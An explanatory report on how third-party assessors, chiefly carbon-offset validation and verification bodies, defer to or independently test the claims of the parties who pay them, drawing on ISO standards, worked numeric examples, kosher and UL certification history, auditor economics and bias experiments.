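# Do third-party assessors judge for themselves? Independence and deference in certification, carbon offset validation and AI safety audits

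## What an accredited assessor does, and what deference means

In third-party assessment, an outside assessor examines a claim and reports whether it holds. The assessed party, such as a factory or the developer of a forest project, makes the claim. The assessor, which different schemes call an auditor, validator, verifier or certifier, signs a statement about it. People who will never see the factory or the forest then rely on that statement.

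How far people can rely on a certificate depends on what the assessor did before signing it. An assessor makes a substantive judgement when it gathers or tests evidence for itself and concludes that the claim is true. It defers when it accepts the assessed party's evidence, or that party's reading of the evidence, without testing either by means that the assessor controls. The certificate looks the same in both cases. Which of the two is usual, and why, is disputed in carbon markets and product certification, and the same question now arises for the outside bodies that examine AI developers.

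### The chain behind a certificate

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. The project developer writes the claim and then hires an accredited assessor, called a validation and verification body (VVB), to check it. In most crediting programmes the developer both selects and pays the VVB, according to the *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality thresholds for credits. The report draws on the views of accreditors, VVBs, programmes and developers. The developer chooses from a short list of VVBs that the programme has approved. The council counted about 80 approved VVBs across 14 programmes.

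An accreditation body oversees the VVB. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, defines accreditation as a third party's formal statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The VVB applies for accreditation, and the accreditation body examines the VVB's systems and staff but doesn't evaluate whether the projects the VVB approved delivered what they promised. The scheme owner, which in carbon markets is a registry such as Verra, writes the rules, approves VVBs, reviews their reports and issues the credits. It is also common for assessors to pay the bodies that accredit them and for developers to pay the registry to register projects and issue credits.

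The buyer of the credit neither chooses the assessor nor pays it directly. ISO's standard for checking greenhouse gas statements, ISO 14064-3 (ISO, 2019), names these roles separately: the "responsible party" provides the statement, the "client" requests the check, and the "intended user" relies on the result. The client may be the responsible party or the programme's administrator. The standard therefore doesn't require the assessed party to pay, and schemes have chosen that arrangement themselves.

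### Validation, verification and assurance

ISO/IEC defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that "specified requirements" are fulfilled. A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, and it can be narrow (the developer used the approved formula) or broad. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2019), standard 17029, which governs validation and verification bodies in every sector, gives the example of requiring a claim to be free from material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to influence the people who rely on it. An assessor applying that broad requirement has to find out whether the claim is true, but one applying the narrow requirement may not have to.

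Under ISO/IEC 17029, validation confirms that a claim about an intended use or projected outcome is plausible, while verification confirms that a claim about past events is truthful. Offset Guide's *How Crediting Programs Address Overestimation* explains that, in a carbon scheme, validation establishes that a proposed project is eligible. This includes its additionality, the claim that the emission reduction would not have happened without the income from credits. At verification, the auditor later checks that the developer collected the monitoring data as the programme requires and calculated the result by the approved method.

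A level of assurance is the degree of confidence in the claim. ISO/IEC 17029 leaves each scheme to define its own levels, and most use two. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Greenhouse gases* (2022), a draft national standard identical to ISO 14064-3, gives the usual definitions. The verifier designs its work to give high but not absolute confidence for reasonable assurance, and reduced confidence for limited assurance. Client and verifier agree on the level before work starts, and the verifier cannot change it midway. Both levels apply only to historical data, so a validator's opinion on a project that does not yet exist carries neither. Limited assurance is common in company reporting, and GHG Protocol's *Land Sector and Removals Guidance* (2026) recommends it as the minimum for a company's emissions inventory.

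"Reasonable assurance" is defined by the extent of the assessor's work and the confidence it should yield. It doesn't require the assessor to look for itself, and an assessor can do a great deal of work on documents that the client supplied. By contrast, the AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale for audits of AI developers, grade audits by how little they rest on the developer's own statements. The standard that "reasonable assurance" implies also varies between fields. Participants in the ICVCM programme warned that reasonable assurance in carbon markets does not meet the standards of a financial audit, although the shared term leads some buyers to think it does.

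Accreditors and market bodies also describe the job differently. Cofrac, the French accreditation body, describes ISO/IEC 17029 as a tool for checking that companies' stated objectives are achievable and that the companies achieve them in practice. ICVCM describes a VVB's task more narrowly, as mainly checking conformity with set criteria within the scope of one engagement.

### Using documents, deferring and leaning

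Critics of assessors often run together three things that have different causes.

Every assessor uses the client's documents, because the client makes the claim being assessed and only the client has most of the records behind it. An auditor who refused to read the developer's sales ledger would learn less and have nothing to test. Using the ledger becomes deference when the assessor treats it as conclusive evidence of how many stoves the developer sold. The distinction is not always clear, because a verifier may test the client's data system with checks of its own design, find that it works, and then rely on its output. That reliance is based on the verifier's own test, at least for what the test covered.

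Leaning means preferring the client's side, for example by reading doubtful evidence in its favour or dropping an awkward finding. An assessor can lean without deferring. It could visit 200 households, collect excellent data, and then exclude the 40 whose answers were unfavourable to the client. An assessor with no stake in the outcome may still defer, accepting the client's figures because it lacks the time or expertise to question them. A deferring assessor repeats the client's errors, including those that hurt the client, while a leaning assessor's errors favour the client.

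ISO/IEC 17029 lists both self-interest, particularly financial self-interest, and familiarity as threats to impartiality. It describes familiarity as trusting another person "instead of seeking evidence". Grouping the two is understandable, because an assessor who wants to please a client can often do so just by not checking. But the remedies differ. Offset Guide lists the usual safeguards against the influence of the developer's payment. Auditors certify that they have no other conflict of interest, programmes limit how often one auditor may verify the same project, and some schemes require different auditors for validation and verification, because a favourable validation could win the auditor the more lucrative verification contract. These measures address the risk of favouring the developer, but a newly rotated auditor with no other ties to the developer can still accept the developer's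 survey without checking it.

ISO/IEC uses "independence" to mean freedom from another party's control and "impartiality" to mean objectivity about the outcome. A VVB that no developer owns or directs is independent in this sense, even if it hopes a developer will hire it again next year. Neither word describes how much evidence the assessor gathered.

### Four things an assessor can do with a claim

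The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's text of ISO 14064-3 lists thirteen techniques for gathering evidence, and a verifier must use at least one of them. The techniques fit roughly onto a four-step scale from most to least deferential.

| Step | What the assessor does | Techniques that usually belong here | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that the document exists | Examination, inquiry | Any false statement in the document |
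| 2 | Checks consistency and arithmetic | Recalculation, tracing, retracing, reconciliation, cross-checking | A false record that agrees with itself |
| 3 | Tests the claim against evidence the assessor gathered | Observation, confirmation, sampling | A wrong assumption that the test does not touch |
| 4 | Forms a separate estimate | Estimate testing with the assessor's own figure or range | Errors in the assessor's own method |

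The fit is loose because the source of the evidence matters more than the name of the technique. Sampling from the developer's completed survey forms belongs at step 2, while sampling households belongs at step 3. Whether the assessor works on site doesn't determine the step either. BSI's *Greenhouse gases guidance on activities and techniques used remotely* includes estimate testing among the techniques a verifier can use at a desk, and an assessor who buys satellite images has gathered evidence without leaving the office.

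In an invented cookstove project, the developer hands out 10,000 efficient stoves and claims that 90% are in use, that each stove in use saves 2 tonnes of firewood a year, and that each tonne saved avoids 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The claim comes to 10,000 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 27,000 credits for the year.

At step 1, the assessor asks for the distribution list, the usage survey and the report on the cooking tests that produced the firewood figure. All three are in the file, so the claim stays at 27,000.

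The assessor opens them at step 2. The multiplication is right and the formula is the one the programme approved, but 400 serial numbers occur twice in the distribution list. Removing the duplicates leaves 9,600 stoves and reduces the claim to 25,920. The assessor also checks the 90% against the interviewers' forms, which support it. But the forms would look the same if the interviewers had visited only the villages nearest the road, or if households had given the answer they thought the visitor wanted.

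At step 3 the assessor draws 200 households at random from the corrected list and sends its own staff to visit them. They find 120 stoves in use, or 60%, with a sampling error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap from 90%. The claim falls to 17,280. The reliability of this check depends heavily on whether the developer knew which households the staff would visit. ISO 14064-3 has verifiers notify the client's staff before a site visit, but recommends that they keep the evidence-gathering plan from the client.

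Until step 4, the assessor accepts that a stove in use saves 2 tonnes of wood. At step 4 it measures the saving itself by weighing the firewood in homes with and without the new stove. Many families keep the old fire burning beside the new stove, and the saving is about 1.2 tonnes, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 1.4. The assessor estimates 10,368 credits, within a range of 8,640 to 12,096. Additionality requires the same kind of work. No document can record what households would have bought if the project had never existed, so an assessor that wants more than the developer's argument has to build its own comparison, for instance with similar villages that the project did not reach.

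A good assessor doesn't need to reach step 4 every time. For a wind farm, a meter reading that agrees with the grid company's records settles most of what matters at verification. The cookstove claim is harder to verify because nearly every term in it is an estimate, and here the rules are stricter than the list of techniques suggests. For reasonable assurance under ISO 14064-3, the verifier must develop its own estimate or range where an estimate has a material effect on the total. The standard also requires a site visit at a first verification, unless the verifier decides from its risk assessment that none is necessary and documents the reason.

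Financial auditors have more latitude over estimates. Under *ISA 540 (Revised)*, a standard from the international auditing standards board (IAASB), an auditor examines a company's accounting estimate in one or more of three ways: looking at later events, testing how management arrived at the figure, or developing the auditor's own figure or range. For the third, the auditor may use management's methods, assumptions or data after evaluating them. Most of the inputs to an assessor's "own" estimate can therefore come from the client. If the stove assessor had built a new spreadsheet using the developer's 90% and 2 tonnes, it would have learned about as much as it did at step 2.

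### What deference costs the person who relies on the certificate

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a measure of the loss. Let *b* be the share of all claims that are sound, *s* the share of sound claims that pass, and *u* the share of unsound claims that pass. The probability that a claim is sound, given that it passed, is

*b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *u*).

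Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an assessor receives 1,000 claims, half of them sound, and passes 95% of the sound ones. That makes 475 deserved certificates. If the assessor mostly checks that documents exist and agree, a careful but false claim will usually get through. If 80% of the unsound claims pass, they add 400 undeserved certificates. A buyer can then expect a certified claim to be sound 54% of the time, compared with 50% before the assessment. If the assessor tests claims well enough that only 20% of the unsound ones pass, there are 100 undeserved certificates, and a certified claim has an 83% chance of being sound.

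How much a certificate raises the probability that a claim is sound depends on the ratio of *s* to *u*. When sound and unsound claims pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, whether the assessor passes nearly everyone or hardly anyone. The lenient assessor's approvals in the example do not deserve attention, but its rare refusals do, because 100 of the 125 claims it refuses are unsound.

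However, a high approval rate is weak evidence of deference. The lenient assessor passes 87.5% of claims. If the stricter assessor receives 1,000 claims, 90% of them sound, and passes 95% of the sound claims and 20% of the unsound ones, it issues 855 deserved certificates and 20 undeserved ones. It also passes 87.5% of claims, but this time 98% of the certificates are deserved. Because the approval rates are the same, telling the two assessors apart requires either a separate way of finding out which claims were sound or a record of how each assessor checked them.

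## The case that checking conformity is the whole of the job

Many people who run certification schemes or work in them would say that an assessor's job is to report whether the assessed party followed the scheme's rules, and that it doesn't have to find out for itself whether a claim is true. On this view, if carbon credits pass an honest check but turn out to be worthless, the rules were at fault and the people who wrote them should answer for it.

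Carbon market bodies defended this view in the summer of 2025. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, had argued in *Science* that auditors chosen and paid by project developers cannot guarantee carbon credits. They pointed to 95 over-credited projects on Verra's registry. Verra published a reply within days. The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies (IAVVB), which represents the auditors, warned in a position paper that mischaracterising their work could undermine trust in it, according to Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025).

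### The argument for a narrow job

The argument starts from a division of labour. ISO/IEC 17029 sets only general requirements for assessors, so each sector needs a separate programme for the detailed rules, as the US accreditation body ANAB explains. A carbon registry's rules set out how developers calculate the emissions expected without the project and what they must show to prove additionality.

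Coglianese and Giles doubted that auditors could judge matters such as additionality. Verra replied that the auditor's job is "not to invent the rules" but to determine whether a project has "credibly followed" them. It argued that the rules already manage uncertainty through "clear, conservative criteria". Its examples were required documents, reserves against risk, project-specific monitoring and deductions for leakage (emissions that a project pushes elsewhere). The IAVVB likewise held that VVBs assess conformity with methodologies and registry rules, while the integrity of the credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator". Coglianese and Giles quoted the IAVVB passages in their answer, which REDD-Monitor reprinted in *Caveat emptor*.

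Someone who thinks a rule is too generous can complain to the body that wrote it. Forrister made this point for the International Emissions Trading Association, a trade body, in *The importance of representing all voices when it comes to the climate*, where he told critics to present their views in the registries' public consultations. Auditors also raise objections this way. In comments for the IAVVB on draft additionality rules for a UN crediting mechanism, Castro (2024) objected that financial tests of additionality rely on figures from proposals rather than the costs developers actually incurred, and he asked for an extra paragraph to address this.

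An auditor with such doubts should still apply the rule, because a common rule, even a mediocre one, makes certificates comparable and gives critics a single text to challenge. Suppose a registry lets developers assume that a forest would shrink by 2% a year without protection, and one VVB believes 1% is more accurate. If that VVB rejects the project, the developer can try another on the registry's approved list. The strict VVB loses the work, the registry may issue the credits anyway, and identical projects get different results depending on who examined them.

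Independent investigation also costs money and takes time, and assessors are already scarce in some places. Developers of African carbon projects attribute 10% to 50% of their delays and cost overruns to VVB bottlenecks, according to EIN Presswire's *New playbook offers guide to developing validation and verification bodies* (2026). These estimates come from the developers, who have reason to complain about audits. Still, projects would wait longer if assessors made their own estimate of every quantity.

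Finally, on payment, Verra observed that the party seeking certification typically pays in financial auditing, food safety and environmental certification, and asked, "Who else would?" It added that projects differ too much for fees to be standardised in advance, so the people closest to a project have to negotiate them. On this argument, what matters is the safeguards around the assessor, including accreditation, review of its reports by the registry's staff, and sanctions for poor work. The IAVVB conceded more, acknowledging "subjective bias" in auditors' work and describing the practical difficulties of dealing with it as "unresolved".

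### Kosher food and fire-safe products

Verra's examples show that client payment is common, but not that it works. The legal scholar Timothy Lytton examined two American cases that offer better evidence. In both, client-paid certifiers appear to have stayed strict for decades.

In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher there was not kosher. Decades later, according to Lytton's *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014), food companies still often got their certificates from individual rabbis. The companies paid these rabbis directly, and the rabbis used the money to supplement small congregational salaries. Under Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg, who took over the Orthodox Union's certification service in 1950, companies instead paid the organisation, which paid its inspectors a fixed salary whether or not the product passed. The leading agencies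 later put independent rabbinic experts in charge of standards and left business development to administrators.

The Orthodox Union now certifies about half a million products a year. Each year its legal department investigates some 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol and acts on about 50, or one for every 10,000 products. The organisation reports these figures itself, and they exclude errors that nobody noticed. Lytton finds the figures credible partly because the major agencies publish several alerts a month about their own mistakes, even though this does some harm to them and their clients.

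In an essay for the Cato Institute, Lytton explains this by the market around the certifiers. Agencies compete on their reputation for reliability. They also depend on one another. For example, an agency that certifies ice cream relies on whichever agency certified the vanilla extract, so it checks that agency's standards and inspections. Five large agencies hold more than 80% of the market, which makes common standards easier to enforce. Only 8% of kosher consumers are religious Jews, but they read labels closely, call the agencies when they find a dairy ingredient in a product marked dairy-free, and warn their friends.

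Underwriters Laboratories (UL) was created in response to the fires that repeatedly destroyed parts of American cities in the nineteenth century. William Henry Merrill, an engineer, began testing building materials and electrical appliances in 1895 with money from fire insurers, and from 1916 UL was funded entirely by manufacturers' fees. It charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed. Councils of outsiders with no commercial interest in the devices had to approve the test results. In larger regions, UL rotated its inspectors among routes to prevent "unconscious carelessness". Insurers, who stood to pay for the fires, made coverage conditional on UL-approved materials. Lytton cites a study of safety standards in the 1970s and 1980s by Ross Cheit, who judged that private standards were mostly reasonable and that the unreasonable ones were more often too strict than too lax. Cheit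 attributed the laboratories' thorough inspections to fee income combined with the threat of liability.

These cases show that an assessor paid by its client need not be lenient. But Lytton warns that two examples cannot establish a general preference for private certification, and he gives counter-examples. In one, a private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people.

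The two successes are also weaker evidence than they seem for Verra's position that the source of the money doesn't matter. Rosenberg and Merrill both took their clients' money, but they weakened the link between the money and the verdict. Rosenberg promoted his own service by telling food companies that a rabbi they paid directly had a conflict of interest.

Carbon markets lack several of the conditions that Lytton identifies. The buyer of a credit has no equivalent of the ingredients list, and can't tell by inspecting a credit whether the tonne it represents is real. An auditor's reputation also matters to a different audience, the developers who choose the auditor. When Verra published performance results for its auditors, one stated purpose was to help developers choose a VVB, and a developer may not want the strictest one. Carbon auditors can also do little of the repeatable testing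 that UL does. A laboratory can burn a second sample of the same material, but nobody can rerun the past ten years in a forest without the project.

Kosher certification is the clearest example of a field where checking conformity is the whole job. A jar of pickles is kosher if it satisfies the dietary laws as the certifying rabbis interpret them, so once the inspector has established that, there is nothing further to verify. A carbon credit can satisfy every rule and still represent no reduction, because it is a claim about the atmosphere. *Private Third-Party Verification of Product Claims* (Lytton, 2023) uses kosher certification to build a general model for verifying "credence qualities", which buyers cannot discern from a product's appearance. But kosher certification is a poor guide to fields where meeting the rules is only a proxy for some other fact.

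### What buyers think they are getting

The conformity view would do buyers little harm if they understood it. They could treat the auditor's signature as evidence that a developer followed the rules, and investigate the rules separately. *Navigating the Risks of Greenwashing in the Voluntary Carbon Market*, from ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, describes the check as confirmation that credits meet a programme's methodologies.

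Sellers often promise more than a conformity check. Coglianese and Giles quote market proponents, including Verra, as claiming that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real". An EIN Presswire release announcing a report for a body that promotes carbon market integrity describes VVBs as providing assurance that reductions are "real, additional, permanent, and properly monitored". *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (Transparency International U.S., 2025) notes that market players cite auditing as evidence of the credits' integrity.

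The auditing company SCS Global Services used both descriptions within two weeks. In May 2026 it announced that it had been approved to audit national and regional forest programmes, and said the audits confirm that reductions meet the programme's requirements (SCS Global Services, 2026). In June, announcing a partnership on certificates for emission cuts in supply chains, it said it would confirm that the reductions are "real, correctly calculated, and backed by evidence". The two products differ, but a customer who read both announcements could reasonably assume that the company does the same kind of work for each.

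Accountants call this difference between what the public thinks a signature promises and what the signer undertakes to do the expectation gap, though the dispute is older than the term. In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, a company's manager had overstated its stock for years, and the auditors had accepted his certificates of the amount. The English Court of Appeal held that they had no duty to take stock themselves, describing an auditor as a watchdog and not a bloodhound. In 1938 it emerged that the American drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported about $19 million of stock and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the stock, and customary procedures did not require them to. The next year, the profession began requiring auditors to observe stocktaking and write to customers to confirm debts.

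The phrase "expectation gap" came into use in the 1970s. In 1978 a commission set up by the American accounting profession concluded that the gap existed and that the users of accounts were not mainly to blame. The problem has since spread to new markets, including crypto. In *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto "Assurance" Work*, the SEC, the US securities regulator, reminded accountants that it can censure them or bar them from practising before it for improper professional conduct.

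This history supports the conformity view in one respect, because the McKesson auditors had followed accepted practice and the remedy was a better rule that every auditor then had to follow. But the new rule required auditors to gather evidence themselves, which shows that a profession can define the job as following rules and still write rules that forbid deference.

### Rules that ask for judgement

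Whether an assessor can follow the rules without judging the substance depends on how the rules are written. In the cookstove example, suppose the registry fixes the firewood saving at 1.0 tonne per stove in use. The assessor then only has to establish how many stoves are in use and doesn't have to judge how much wood each one saves. If 60% of the 9,600 stoves are in use, the project earns 8,640 credits.

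Suppose the rule asks for a "conservative" estimate instead. The developer's cooking tests gave 2.3 tonnes, so it claims 2.0 and points to the deduction. If the true saving is about 1.2 tonnes, the claim is still far too high. The assessor can accept the developer's tests as the benchmark, which is deference, or look for its own, which is substantive judgement. Verra used the word "credible" in defining the auditor's job, and that word creates the same choice.

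The field's own standards acknowledge the need for judgement. ISO/IEC's guidelines for validation and verification programmes list "professional judgement" on matters material to the claim among the assessor's tasks, along with a review of how the data was defined and collected. Giles told Mongabay, for *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), that she had counted more than 100 auditor judgements in a single audit. She is a party to the dispute, but Verra's own defence of negotiated fees supports her point. Verra argues that each project is "deeply complex and context-specific", and rules written in advance will settle less of such a project. The wider testing and certification industry also expects its people to exercise judgement. TIC Council's *Quality Infrastructure Framework for the Digitalised World* (2026), a position paper from its trade association,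 accepts automation for low-risk, repeatable checks but calls for closer supervision by qualified experts where safety is at stake. It leaves accountability for every conformity decision with the certifying organisation.

A defender of the conformity view can reply that registries should replace the vague words with fixed figures. A fixed figure moves the judgement to the registry, where anyone can inspect it, and treats every developer alike. But fixed figures can cause errors that no assessor working to the rules would report. Suppose stoves save 0.8 tonnes in half of all project areas and 1.6 in the other half, and the registry sets a default of 1.2. The default is right on average if every developer uses it. If developers may measure the saving instead, those in the 1.6 areas will measure and those in the 0.8 areas will take the default, so every project on the default receives 50% too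 many credits. Each assessor could truthfully report that the developer had followed the rules. The registry would have to correct the error, but its fees, as Coglianese and Giles point out, depend on the number of credits claimed.

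## The case that an assessor paid by its subject cannot be independent

In the *Science* editorial *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, which drew Verra's reply, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that auditors tend to favour the developers who choose and pay them. If they are right, narrowing the job to a conformity check doesn't help, because an auditor who only has to decide whether a figure is "conservative" can still favour the developer. Giles said in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* that auditors are not unbiased assessors of the facts, whether their role is described narrowly or broadly.

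Giles and Coglianese describe two causes of bias in auditors, one economic and one psychological, without accusing them of fraud. An auditor knows it may lose the client if it refuses a claim. People who work for a client also come to read the evidence as the client does, usually without noticing. Heavier penalties should restrain an auditor that weighs the consequences, but they may do little to change the judgment of one that sincerely believes its reading.

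In many markets, an inflated claim hurts someone, who then has a reason to object. Giles and Coglianese see no such party in carbon markets, where inflated claims let developers sell more credits, registries collect more fees, auditors keep their clients and buyers get more credits for their money. In their longer report, quoted by the climate news outlet Drilled, they write that this arrangement "reinforces the economic incentives and cognitive biases" that already affect auditing.

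The claim about buyers is open to doubt, because a buyer wastes its money if its credits are later discredited. The podcast's host put the value of the offset market at about $2 billion in 2021 and $500 million in 2024, while studies in that period cast doubt on many projects. But a collapse in confidence hurts all projects, honest or not, while the gain from inflating one project goes to the people involved in it. So each of them can profit from an inflated claim even if they would all be better off in a stricter market.

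### What a client is worth to its auditor

The economic argument draws on a model of company audits from *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981). *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out its steps. An auditor's first year with a client costs more than later years because the auditor has to learn the client's business and records. Auditors competing for a new client know that the winner will then have a cost advantage over its rivals, so they bid below cost, which is called low-balling. The winner recovers its loss by charging more than cost in later years. It receives this excess, which economists call a quasi-rent, only while the client stays.

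Suppose each year's audit costs 80,000 and learning the client's records costs another 100,000, once. Competition pushes the first year's fee down to 80,000, which leaves the auditor 100,000 short. It then charges 100,000 in each of the next five years, earning 20,000 a year above cost, and breaks even over the six years. A rival can't profitably undercut it, because the rival would also have to spend 100,000 learning the records. But after the first year the auditor has already spent that money and will recover it only if the client keeps rehiring the auditor, which gives the client leverage.

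Let *V* be the value of keeping the client, *p* the chance that someone exposes an unsound claim after the auditor signs it, and *L* the auditor's loss if that happens. If refusing to sign would lose the client, signing pays when

*p* × *L* < *V*.

In the illustration, *V* is 20,000 a year for five years, or 100,000. At a 2% chance of exposure, only a loss above 5 million deters the auditor, because 2% of 5 million is 100,000. This calculation ignores that money next year is worth less than money today, and it assumes that a refusal would certainly lose the client. If a refusal loses the client only half the time, the auditor has 50,000 at stake, and a loss above 2.5 million is enough to deter it.

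DeAngelo argued that paid auditors can have a reason not to be lenient. An auditor caught helping one client may lose others, so its income from them acts as what she called a "collateral bond". In the example, a firm with ten clients of equal value has only 900,000 at stake in the other nine, and 2% of that is 18,000, far less than the 100,000 it gains by signing. A firm with 500 clients reaches the 5 million threshold if a tenth of them leave. DeAngelo therefore expected larger audit firms to be more independent. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown auditing to have a significant learning curve, the assumption from which the rest of the model follows.

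A second paper, *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a fault in the client's accounts and report it. The threat of losing a client most directly discourages reporting. But an auditor can also avoid the dilemma by not looking for faults, which is hard to prove because the file then contains no suppressed finding.

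Carbon markets may also reverse the effect of an auditor's other clients. In DeAngelo's model, these clients restrain the auditor because they leave if it is known to be lenient, but Giles told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that developers would abandon an auditor known to be strict. In her view, research suggests that auditors should be refusing about 80% of credits, and an auditor that did so would never be hired again. She argued that no registry's supervision can outweigh an auditor's need to stay in business. If such an auditor has 20 clients worth 100,000 each, it risks 2 million by refusing, and at a 2% chance of exposure only a loss above 100 million would deter it from signing.

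That is the extreme case, and an auditor that cuts a few claims by 10% might lose no clients. Giles also gave an example that suggests exposure can do an auditor little harm. Four auditors approved the Kariba forest protection project, which received up to 30 times the credits it deserved, and she said all four are still auditing.

### Shopping for a lenient assessor

Clients can also get favourable results by choosing a generous assessor, even if no assessor changes its judgement to please them. Imagine five honest assessors who would credit the same ambiguous project with 8,000, 9,000, 10,000, 11,000 and 12,000 tonnes, and suppose that the true figure is 10,000, so they are right on average. A developer that knows their habits hires the fifth and receives 20% too many credits. If other developers do the same, the fifth assessor's business grows and the first has to loosen its standards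 or leave the market.

Assessor shopping differs from pressure on an assessor already at work. A long contract that the developer cannot cancel would reduce the pressure, but it would not affect the developer's choice of assessor before signing. Random assignment would address that choice. Shopping also succeeds only if the developer can predict which assessors are lenient, whether from its own past audits, from other developers or from published decisions.

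The claim that carbon project developers shop for lenient auditors is mostly an inference from incentives. Giles says that auditors compete for developers' business and that nobody has to mention the pressure because everybody understands it. That is plausible, but unspoken pressure is hard to test for. Evidence from company audits points the other way. In an essay from a Bocconi University thesis, Erinc and Angela Pettinicchio measured audit quality using inspection findings by the US audit regulator, the PCAOB. They found that companies tended to prefer auditors with better inspection results.

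Investors and lenders may charge a publicly traded company more if its auditor looks weak. A carbon developer gains from a strict auditor only if buyers pay more for credits that auditor approved. Whether developers choose a lenient auditor or a credible one therefore depends on how closely buyers check who the auditor is.

### Taking the client's side without noticing

The second mechanism, self-serving bias, doesn't require an assessor to calculate anything. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on it, one with professional auditors and two with members of the public.

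The professionals were 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. In one, a sports shop had sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for a potential outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards the company when they worked for it, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

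This part of the study also bears on deference. Moore and colleagues pointed out that auditors rarely produce their own valuation and instead decide whether to accept the treatment the client proposes. The researchers therefore asked some participants to work out the right accounting before they saw the company's answer, and others to do so afterwards. The order made no significant difference. But both groups worked from the same short description, so the experiment could not test whether gathering separate evidence helps.

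In the second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, each made up of a buyer, a seller and their two agents. All four read the same information about a company called E-Settle, which eight professors of accounting and finance had valued at $14 million. Each agent first advised their client openly, then gave the researchers a private valuation. The researchers told the agents to be as impartial as possible in this valuation and offered them a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of the professors' figure.

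| Private valuation by | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Buyers' agents | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Gap | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |

The agents knew that their role had affected them but underestimated how much. In the second experiment, buyers' agents thought the role had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but their figures were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of agents bet that they had come within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% had.

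The researchers expected money to make the bias worse. In the second experiment, they paid some agents a flat $9, tied others' pay to the sale price, and let the clients of a third group award them up to $10 in "future business" afterwards. The pay scheme had no significant effect on private valuations. Agents on the flat fee favoured their client even though they gained nothing by it. But with only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

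Pay did change what agents told their clients. About half of those who received the flat fee or whose pay was tied to the price endorsed the client's valuation without changes, but only 17% of those hoping for future business did. Two thirds of this last group's revisions were even more favourable to the client. These agents deferred less but favoured the client at least as much, so an assessor's corrections are not in themselves a sign that it is resisting the client.

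The third experiment gave every agent a flat fee and varied how well agent and client knew each other. Some pairs never met, some sat side by side exchanging paperwork, and some spent a few minutes talking about their home towns and hobbies. The agents' private valuations again favoured their clients. The average bias was $1.4 million among agents who never met their client and $3.5 million among the rest, but a gap of that size could have arisen by chance. Rules that only limit contact between assessor and client may therefore leave much of the bias in place.

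Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, who often don't realise how far it has gone. *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors’ Willingness to Challenge Management’s Preferred Accounting* reports a related effect from an experiment. When auditors thought of good client service as a sign of commitment, those who served the client better were less willing to challenge its accounting. The difference disappeared when they thought of good service as progress towards a goal.

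Giles described an experiment, without naming it, in which financial auditors became more biased when they had to justify their reasoning to a small board. The researchers had hoped this would make the auditors think twice, but they held to the client's view more firmly. The result is hard to weigh without knowing who sat on the board and whether the auditors had already reached a verdict. Earlier research that Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman discuss suggests that both could matter. People move towards the known preferences of those they answer to, and they tend to bring their beliefs into line with positions they have already taken, so justifying a finished verdict to a panel may mainly give an auditor practice in defending it.

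### Why ambiguity strengthens both mechanisms

A verifier has much more room for favouritism when judging additionality than when reading a wind farm's meter. "No quantitative measurement can demonstrate that a project is additional or permanent," Giles and Coglianese wrote, as quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets*. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) adds that auditors usually cannot measure leakage directly either, and that many of their assessments are qualitative.

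Ambiguity lowers an auditor's chance of being exposed. It is hard to prove that a generous assumption about deforestation was wrong, and if somebody does, the auditor can say that a reasonable person might have accepted it at the time. If the chance of exposure in the earlier illustration falls from 2% to 0.5%, the loss needed to deter the auditor rises from 5 million to 20 million. Ambiguity also spreads honest assessors' estimates further apart, so the subject gains more by shopping around for a favorable one.

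Self-serving bias requires ambiguity too, because an auditor can't sincerely misread a figure with only one reading. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman chose cases without a clear answer for this reason. Where many judgements feed into one total, a small bias in each can produce a large error. The cookstove claim multiplies three estimates. If an assessor accepts a figure 10% too high for each, the total is 33% too high (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33). With ten such factors, each only 5% too high, the excess is 63%. A reviewer would not find any single judgement in either case unreasonable.

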